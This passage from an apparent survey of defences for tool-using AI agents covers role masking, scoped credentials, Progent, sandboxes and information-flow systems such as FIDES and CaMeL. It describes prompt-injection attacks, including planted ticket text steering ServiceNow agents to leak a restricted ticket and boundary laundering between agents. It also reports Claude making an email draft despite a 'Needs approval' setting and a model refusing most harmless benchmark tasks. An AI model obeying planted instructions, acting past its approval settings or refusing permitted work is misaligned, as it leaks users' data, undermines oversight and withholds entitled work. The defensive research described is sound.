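- the places it can send data, such as approved email addresses or websites;
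- the time its credentials last, so that they expire when the task ends.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that software can check whether the current step needs a tool at all, and can remove sensitive fields from a tool's output before the model reads it. It also recommends that a subagent never receive more authority than its part of the job requires. Some limits are simple on/off settings. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Teams team management AI agent* describes an agent that other companies' agents can call only if an administrator allows it.

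An expiry time mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. It would not have stopped Costello's attack, which needed only one read and one write during a genuine task.

Most organisations grant far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. Agents make this worse because developers give them many tools from the start so that they can handle unexpected jobs. Agents also choose tools with more privileges than they need. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30 percent of cases, although a more limited tool would have done the job.

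### Role masking

On ServiceNow's platform, an agent normally takes on all the roles of the person who starts it. Role masking removes any role that an administrator has not approved for that agent. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, a mask can only remove roles, so an agent never gains a role that the user lacks.

Workflows, agents and some tools can each have a mask. If *U* is the set of roles the user holds, and *W*, *A* and *S* are the approved lists for the workflow, the agent and the tool, the tool runs with

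*U* ∩ *W* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*,

which means only the roles that appear in all four. Suppose an administrator can read tickets, edit tickets and manage accounts. If the workflow's list contains the two ticket roles and the agent's list contains reading tickets and managing accounts, the agent can only read tickets.

At each layer, the platform also checks whether the remaining roles are enough to start the next component. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes this order for a workflow that calls an agent, which then calls a tool. It doesn't cover an agent that recruits another through discovery, as happened in Costello's test, so an administrator would be wise to apply role masking to both agents.

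Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that ServiceNow introduced role masking in December 2025, the month after Costello published the attack, and made it a required part of setting up an agent. But the administrator still decides how many roles are on the list. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (November 2026) describes shared agents that start with a minimum set of roles, to which each business unit can add its own. As units add roles, the list grows to cover all their needs, and it gives little protection when the person who starts the agent holds most of those roles, as an administrator might.

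Masking does not apply to an agent with its own account, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. Such an agent has all of that account's roles, whoever starts it, so it can do things that the person asking cannot. Tymshare's compiler also had permissions that its user lacked when it overwrote the billing file. ServiceNow says administrators can, and should, give the account only the roles the agent needs.

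Under ServiceNow's newer default, nobody can start an agent unless an access rule allows it. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, older installations keep the permissive default after an upgrade unless an administrator opts in to the stricter one. The stricter default also covers skills, flows and flow actions, which agents can use as tools, according to ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*.

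### Which limits would have protected the ticket

In Costello's attack, the sorting agent recruited the records agent, which copied text from the restricted ticket, INC0000001, into the attacker's ticket, INC0000002. The table applies different limits to this attack, one at a time.

| Limit | Can an agent read INC0000001? | Can it copy the text into INC0000002? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent has a role for editing tickets | Yes | No |
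| Both keep roles for reading and editing tickets but lose the administrator role | Yes, if the reading role covers that ticket | Yes |
| The agents are in separate teams | Perhaps | No, because the sorting agent can't edit tickets |
| The agents can edit only INC0000002 | Yes | Yes |
| The agents can read only INC0000002 | No | No |
| The agents can change only a ticket's category, chosen from a fixed list | Yes | No |

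Removing the right to edit tickets stops the copy, but it also makes the records agent nearly useless. According to AppOmni, that agent can work on any table under ServiceNow's general "task" table. A company that wants this agent will probably leave it the ticket roles and remove only the more powerful ones. That might well stop another of Costello's attacks, in which agents made the attacker an administrator. But it does not stop the copy, because a role for editing tickets applies to every ticket it can reach, not just the one the administrator asked about.

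Separate teams would have stopped this attack. But if the administrator had asked the records agent to update INC0000002, that agent would have read the planted text and had the rights to carry out its instructions. Costello acknowledged that this kind of risk would remain.

A limit on individual records has to cover the right action. A rule against reading other tickets would have stopped the theft at the first step, but a rule against editing them would have had no effect, because the leaked text went into the ticket that the administrator wanted the agent to handle.

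Software could limit the agents to one ticket without judging whether any text looks suspicious. The administrator named INC0000002 before the agents read the planted instructions, so the harness could take the ticket number from that request and block all others. Nothing in the ticket could then change the limit. ServiceNow's masks contain only roles, so a company would have to build this limit into a tool, such as one that always opens the current ticket instead of accepting a ticket number from the model.

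### Permissions tied to one task

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested credentials that work only for certain actions on certain resources. The main experiment tested five small models, with roughly three to eight billion parameters, on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a file while the model also reads planted text containing an instruction to delete it.

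Hagverdiyev recorded the first request a model made after reading the planted text, then submitted the same request under different credentials, restoring the simulated environment each time. The broad credential was genuine and belonged to the right task, but unlike the scoped credentials, it didn't limit actions or resources.

With the broad credential, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9 to 37.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. With the scoped credentials, it carried out none and refused no tool request that the task permitted. The requests were identical in both conditions, so the planted text had misled the models just as often.

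Hagverdiyev points out that a result of zero is expected from software that enforces a correct list. The researcher wrote the list for each scenario in advance, so the experiment shows that such limits work when they are set correctly, but not how hard it is to set them correctly. It also didn't measure whether the models completed their tasks. After a refusal, the model's next step was safe in 54 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

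The checks had median response times of about two milliseconds or less for most credentials, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when the service consulted a separate policy program. A person takes thousands of times longer to notice a request, read it and decide.

This kind of permission cannot detect misuse of an action it allows. In an earlier trial, one model paid a legitimate bill twice, and its permission covered the payment but did not limit how many times it could be made. Similarly, permission to edit INC0000002 does not control what text goes into it.

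### Letting a model write the rules

Few companies could write permissions by hand for every employee request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which a language model writes the rules for each task and an ordinary program enforces them.

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a tool based on their arguments, which are the details the agent fills in. One rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice", and another might allow an agent to read no more than 20 emails. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it gives the agent the reason for the block so the agent can try another way.

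The rules can change during a task. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

1. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules to allow this, which need approval because they give the agent more access.
3. The agent finds out the user's Slack name, and the model limits messages to that name. Progent applies this at once because it only removes access.
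4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks it.

The planted email might also lead the model to propose a rule that allows the message, but that rule would give the agent more access, so it would need approval. Progent automatically applies new rules *P′* only if they allow no tool calls that the current rules *P* forbid. Formally, *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A* gives the set of tool calls that a set of rules allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, makes this comparison, so the result does not depend on a language model.

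Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent in a second benchmark, ASB. Most of the remaining failures in ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a coordinator with six specialist agents, using one set of rules for the whole group. It stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

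The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so these results did not depend on human judgement. Only 6 percent of rule changes in AgentDojo were expansions, so asking a person to approve them would cause few interruptions. No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. The people in Hossain's experiment were much less reliable.

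*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses this objection in principle. When Shi and colleagues planted text designed to loosen the rules and left automatic approval on, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

In the AgentDojo tests, Progent let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools for any task. If a company also allowed ticket searches for any task, a planted instruction could still make an agent open INC0000001. Whether the data leaked would then depend on how tightly the rules limited the edit to INC0000002.

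### Rules that are too loose or too tight

A low attack rate doesn't show what access a defence would have granted if the agent had asked for it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such access by presenting several defences with tool calls that the AgentDojo tasks did not need.

In one task, the user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The correct action changes payment 7 to 1,200. Progent's rules let the agent use the right tool on the right payment but did not fix the amount, so they also allowed the agent to change the payment to 0 or 0.01.

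The table compares three defences with two reference points. The first allows the tools each task needs with any arguments, and the second allows only the exact arguments in the benchmark's own solution. Excess access is the share of unneeded calls that each defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do. The ranges cover two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the rules or judged the calls.

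| Defence | Excess access allowed | Attacks it would allow, out of 609 | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 99 | not measured |
| Progent | 10.3–13.1% | 34–36 | 0–5 points |
| Permission Assistant (a model judges each call) | 8.1–12.9% | 25–39 | 11–16 points |
| AC4A (a model writes fixed rules for each task) | 9.0–11.1% | 46 | 35–46 points |
| Exact arguments from the solution | 0.2% | 1 | not measured |

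An attack counts as allowed if the defence would permit every tool call the attack needs, even if the agent would never make those calls. These numbers therefore measure how much a company still relies on its model to resist attacks. Rules that limit only which tools the agent can call allow many more attacks than rules that also limit the arguments it can pass to them.

AC4A's rules were too tight. They blocked 29 to 39 percent of the calls that an average task required, and the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 86 percent to 51 or 39 percent. A company that lost that much work would probably widen the permissions or switch the defence off. But Progent left about as much access open as AC4A and reduced task completion far less, so narrow permissions don't have to cause a large loss.

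Part of Progent's advantage may come from revising its rules as the agent learns more. When Sharma and colleagues made it keep its initial rules, excess access rose by 24 to 56 percent, depending on the model, while the share of necessary calls it allowed hardly changed. Revision can also cause mistakes, because Progent sometimes allowed a legitimate call at one point and refused it at another where it was equally valid.

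ServiceNow's access rules can also be too tight. An agent runs only if the user meets the access rules of every component assigned to it, including components the job would never use. An administrator under pressure to get the agent working might give the user a broader role.

Several projects try to reduce the work of setting permissions. *PRISM* (2026) removes tools from an agent and checks whether it can still complete the task, then uses the results to estimate which other combinations of tools would work. This suits a new agent, which has no record of past use. But *PRISM* only selects which tools an agent gets, and both tools in the ServiceNow leak have genuine uses, so the smallest set that works could still include them.

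Another system, PAuth, derives permissions from the wording of the request. Hagverdiyev reports that it could authorise 71 of 100 tasks as users had originally worded them, while the other 29 needed the user's authorisation. It could authorise all 100 after someone had made the wording more precise. Asking the user in those 29 cases is a sensible use of their time, because they know what they want.

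### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes the sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system stops the agent's commands from changing files outside chosen folders, and a separate program lets them connect only to approved internet addresses. The design needs both limits because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

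Anthropic found that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 percent in its internal use. With the same cut, the illustrative 40-action task would stop for approval six or seven times instead of 40 and take about 24 minutes instead of 100. Inside the sandbox, limits replace approvals, and the agent asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits.

Anthropic's web version of Claude Code also keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, so an attacker who took over the agent could not steal them from it. The agent holds a limited credential instead. A separate program checks each request, including whether it sends code to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in a project), and attaches the real credential only if the request passes.

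Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak the data it can read. The built-in sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs, not its file tools or its connections to outside services. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted outgoing routes. An approved address is safe only if an attacker cannot collect data there.

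### What users see and what the software enforces

Users may have less control over an agent's permissions than the settings suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even with "Needs approval" selected. The software had marked the action as not requiring approval, according to the browser's log, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. A draft is harmless until someone sends it, but a company that relied on this setting as a human checkpoint would have wrongly believed that a person had to approve each use of the tool.

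Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, did not let users revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions kept it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked users to approve every action that its permissions covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such permissions to set and opened Gmail without asking. These products change often, so some of this may be out of date.

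Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant approval requests or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. The research proposals more often enforce fixed rules, but only 6 of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. None of them combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on AI. Administrators should therefore test what a setting does with a forbidden action.

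### Tasks that need broad access

Suppose the administrator asks an agent to find earlier tickets about the same fault and add the solution to INC0000002. The agent then needs to read other tickets, perhaps including INC0000001, and write what it learns into a ticket that an outsider can open. No list of permitted tools or tickets can allow this job and block the theft, because both need the same permissions.

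The company could run the search with the rights of the person who filed the ticket, so the agent finds only what that person may see. This is safe, but it hides any solution recorded in a restricted ticket. Alternatively, one agent could search the restricted tickets and return only the number of a published help article, which a second agent would add to INC0000002. An article number can carry almost no stolen text, but somebody has to design the exchange, and it works only for answers that fit the format.

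Access rules failed in *OMNI-LEAK* for a similar reason: the employee whose question triggered the leak was allowed to see the social security numbers. Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, and each action in such a leak may be legitimate. Software has to track where text came from to let an agent read INC0000001 and edit INC0000002 without copying text from the first to the second.

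## Can software follow the data and block the leak itself?

Software can block such a leak if each piece of data has a label listing who may read it, and the label stays attached while agents copy, summarise and pass on the data. Security researchers call this information-flow control. It would have blocked the copy in the ServiceNow attack, whatever the planted text told the agents to do. The main systems stopped all or nearly all the attacks in their tests. With older models, they also stopped agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, but this happens much less with stronger models. In one experiment with GPT-5, an agent completed 73 percent of its tasks without asking anyone for approval. The method works less well when labels are wrong or missing, and it can't determine whether a company wants to release restricted data.

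### Labels and the rule for readers

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides the method into three steps:

1. Label each piece of data as it reaches the agent. One label records whether the source is trusted, and another lists the people who may read the data.
2. Carry the labels along. Text made from several sources counts as untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read it.
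3. Check the labels before each tool call, then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

An ordinary program does the checking, so an attacker who fools the model cannot change the result.

When an agent combines text from sources whose permitted readers are the sets *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, the permitted readers of the combined text are *S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ …, the people who appear in every set. If *R* is the set of people who can read a place, the agent may write the text there only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning everyone in *R* is also in *S*, so that nobody gains access to anything new.

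Suppose the administrator and a personnel manager may read the restricted ticket, INC0000001, while the administrator and the attacker may read the attacker's ticket, INC0000002. After an agent has read both, only the administrator may read what it writes.

| What the agent tries to do | Who may read the text | Who can read the destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a summary of INC0000002 to INC0000002, having read nothing else | Administrator, attacker | Administrator, attacker | Allow |
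| Copy INC0000001 into INC0000002 after reading both | Administrator | Administrator, attacker | Refuse |
| Show the administrator a summary of both tickets | Administrator | Administrator | Allow |

ServiceNow's access lists already hold most of the information this rule needs, whereas the message filter in *AgentLeak* needed a specialist to list the permitted fields for every task.

The rule also catches honest mistakes. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya's email contains unpublished sales figures, and another email is from Marco, who is curious about the figures. Once the agent has read both, its reply can go only to people who are allowed to read both emails, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not send it to Marco automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the software could send him the reply.

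The trust label supports a second rule, which permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text has influenced the agent's decision to take it. Microsoft's researchers let data leave if either rule is satisfied. If a user tells an agent to send a confidential report to a client, and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the report can go out, on the assumption that the user meant to send it. Costello's attack would have failed this second rule, because the agent had read the attacker's ticket. But an agent that misunderstands a genuine request could still overshare. A company can require both rules instead, but then an agent that had read an outsider's ticket could not even add a summary to it.

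### Separating reading from acting

The simplest version of this method keeps one running label for everything an agent has read. Once the agent reads one outside ticket, all its later decisions count as untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

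| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a very limited answer, such as yes or no. A separate step acts on the answers | Get its own document wrongly included or left out |
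| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools but sees only placeholders for untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Distort the text that the quarantined model produces |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a whole program, which can call tools and quarantined models | Distort text inside the planned steps |

A ticket sorter could use a version of map-reduce in which an isolated model reads INC0000002 and returns one category from a fixed list, and ordinary code files the ticket. At worst, the attacker could get the ticket filed in the wrong category.

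These patterns restrict which actions an agent takes but don't check who may read the data. When the job is to find earlier solutions and add them to INC0000002, a fixed plan would not stop the agent from including text from INC0000001, so the software also needs labels.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, combines labels with the dual LLM pattern. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the agent's current one, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can then do three things with it:

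- pass it to another tool, in which case FIDES checks the variable's own label;
- ask a quarantined model a question about it and get the answer in a new variable;
- open it, which adds the variable's label to everything the agent does afterwards.

The agent can also require the quarantined model to answer yes or no. Such an answer carries only one bit of information, so a company may decide to let an agent act on it even when it comes from untrusted text.

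When the agent looks for earlier solutions, each old ticket could have its own variable. FIDES could then let the agent add text from tickets the outsider may read and block text from INC0000001.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. The attack count leaves out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

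| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| One running label, rules enforced | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, rules switched off | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four areas, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks, FIDES 50 percent and the agent with one running label 42 percent. Some of this loss was intentional, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. In other cases GPT-4o confused variable names or made wrong or unnecessary tool calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the agent with one running label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

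The attack results somewhat overstate how well the method works. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear. The zero result shows that the rules hold when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will be.

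### CaMeL

CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses the code-then-execute pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model receives the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, then writes a Python program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs the program and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model when necessary. It also records where each value came from and checks any security rules before each tool call. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new step.

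If the administrator asked CaMeL to sort INC0000002, the program would read that ticket, choose a category and update the ticket. It would contain no step for reading INC0000001, and nothing in INC0000002 could add one.

Reports disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when an adapted version was run on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under SecureClaw's own defence. Some of the difference probably comes from the models and the setup. CaMeL's planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs exact documentation of what every tool returns. It also can't add a step if the data turns out to require one, and Peters-Gill and colleagues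 attribute most of the failed tasks in their tests to this second limitation.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Putting CaMeL in every agent does not make the whole system safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The attack worked as follows:

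1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planner never saw them, so its program did not change.
2. The orchestrator had a quarantined model summarise the records, and its own program did not change either.
3. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker.

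The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the variables keep their labels as they move between agents.

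The team then split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that worked, no CaMeL | Attacks that worked, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
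| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Fable 5's scores look low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly having recognised a security test. On the other 45, multi-CaMeL reduced its completion rate only from 91 to 84 percent. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, the completion rate fell from 88 to 80 percent for GPT-5.5, from 88 to 68 percent for Fable 5 and from 81 to 48 percent for GPT-4.1. Stronger models tend to lose less, though not consistently.

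GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without help, so the benchmark cannot show much benefit from multi-CaMeL for the strongest models. Multi-CaMeL still adds a guarantee that does not depend on how well a model resists attacks. The guarantee covers systems in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Systems whose agents share a memory or contact one another freely would need an extended version. ServiceNow's agents can find one another while they work, so they may not fit this structure.

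Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran all of these tests without rules about who may read what. The results show that planted text could not add actions, but they do not show that agents kept restricted data out of the actions they had planned. The team repeated the *OMNI-LEAK* attack against agents that were each protected by CaMeL, and it failed in all five trials because the database agent's program contained no step for opening the private table.

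Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, propose a looser defence that combines four measures. They tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, on six agents that analysed financial documents. They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three.

| Defence | Attacks through user input | Through tool outputs | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator |
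|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual traffic between agents | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. Weighting the last row by the number of attack types gives 3.2 percent, so one of the published figures seems to be wrong, but the reduction is large either way. The four measures add 225 milliseconds to a job that takes 4.8 seconds.

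The result for signed messages is harder to interpret. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but in the ServiceNow attack the sorting agent really did send the request, so its signature would have been valid. The record of origin could help, but only if the receiving agent trusts a request less when it was prompted by an outsider's text. The text checks also rely on a classifier that raises a false alarm 2.3 percent of the time. If that rate applies to each message independently, nearly 30 percent of jobs with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy used fixed attack texts and warn that an attacker who adapts may do better.

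### How many approvals remain

Most of these studies compare a defended agent that never asks for help with an undefended one that may do anything. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this is the wrong comparison, because companies already make agents ask before they take consequential actions. It is more useful to measure how far labels can reduce the number of those approvals.

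They propose two measures. If *v* is the number of actions in a task that fail the label check and so need approval, then

- the approval load is the sum of *v* over all completed tasks;
- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks completed with no approvals. The researchers, again from Microsoft, compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first asks for approval of every consequential action. The second uses one running label and asks only when an action breaks a rule. The third is FIDES, and the fourth is Prudentia, a version of FIDES that plans around the rules.

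| Model and measure | Asks every time | One running label | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: approval load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o: completed with no approvals | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o: completed with any number | 72.2% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini: approval load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o3-mini: completed with no approvals | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
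| o3-mini: completed with any number | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini: approval load | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| o4-mini: completed with no approvals | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| o4-mini: completed with any number | 70.1% | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5: approval load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5: completed with no approvals | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5: completed with any number | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

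With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 86 percent fewer approvals than the agent that always asked, and it completed more tasks. Allowing one approval per task raised its completion rate from 72.7 to 79.5 percent, almost its maximum. At two and a quarter minutes per approval, as in the earlier 40-action example, the delay across the whole benchmark falls from 117 minutes to about 16. GPT-4o used Prudentia's extra options badly and did better with plain FIDES on both measures of autonomy.

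Unlike FIDES, Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and rules, makes it justify opening a variable, and can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an emailed to-do list with ten items, where the user might have to approve ten separate actions. If the user endorses the email instead, the agent can read the list as trusted text and carry out all ten. But if the email is poisoned, the endorsement also lets the agent carry out the attacker's instructions without separate approval.

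The researchers also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and upvote posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the site and model, and it needed one to four approvals per task on average. Attackers never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. These tasks were easy to handle with labels, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

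No attack succeeded on AgentDojo either, but in that test Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every good request and stop every bad one. The people in Hossain's experiment rejected some good requests and let some bad ones through. Prudentia would therefore leave some risk in the requests that still reach a person, though there would be far fewer of them.

Prudentia costs more to run than FIDES or an agent with one running label. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with one running label, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia took two to three times as many turns as the agent with one running label. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs, and a few cents is much cheaper than a minute of an employee's time. These defences can add far more overhead when an agent operates a computer through its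 screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of FIDES added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step. A version of CaMeL, which plans once, added 1.88 times that number.

### Labels that spread too far

Combined data always gets the stricter label, so restrictions accumulate, which specialists call label creep. If an agent reads INC0000001 and keeps its memory, software that uses one running label will later refuse the agent's update to an unrelated customer's ticket, even if the update contains nothing from INC0000001. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

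In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how the arrangement of agents affects the spread of sensitive labels. They generated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, made some tool calls sensitive and measured the share of calls that ended up with a sensitive label. A central orchestrator raised that share because all the text passes through it, so it picks up the strictest label and gives it to whatever it handles next. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate.

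Direct links therefore help, but each one is another route to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Using more agents also reduced the spread, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, which fits Costello's advice to divide agents into small teams. But labels still spread in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove them. Their simulation included no such method and no language models, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown.

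A less strict approach labels an answer only with the sources that influenced it. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds those sources and then regenerates the answer from them alone. This would let more work through, but identifying the right sources is difficult when a model has mixed them together.

### Wrong labels and missing ones

The software enforces labels even when they are wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although someone might have shared it more widely. Missing those extra readers only causes unnecessary refusals, but labels that are too permissive cause leaks. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a feature that labels content from private code repositories as private and trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's message into one of them, any instructions in the message would presumably be labelled trusted too.

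Labels also have to cover every tool. Microsoft's support for them in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, is experimental and doesn't yet cover all tools. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to tools from other suppliers, but somebody must describe the output of each supplier's tools, write code to carry the labels through and set a rule. A company that connected only its ticket system would have no protection when an agent copied a ticket into an unlabelled chat channel.

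Data can also escape without anyone copying it. Suppose a restricted ticket records whether an employee is about to be dismissed, and an agent closes a second ticket only if the answer is yes. Anyone who can see the second ticket learns the answer. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, because Costa and colleagues judged that a rule strict enough to stop it would block too much ordinary work. CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of these leaks too. They usually reveal very little at a time, which is enough to disclose a dismissal but makes them a poor way to steal a list of social security numbers.

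*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for finding data flows that ordinary labels miss. It looks for data that a model has reworded, that influenced a decision or that an agent remembered from an earlier session. On 400 scenarios, it detected flows from sources to outgoing actions much better than FIDES. But it analyses records after the agent has finished, so it can't prevent the leaks it reveals.

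### Releases that somebody wants

Some legitimate work breaks the reader rule. INC0000001 might contain the only known fix for a fault, along with private details about an employee. If a customer with the same fault needs the fix, the administrator may want to send only the sentence that describes it, but the software checks only whether the customer is on the list of readers, so it would block the message.

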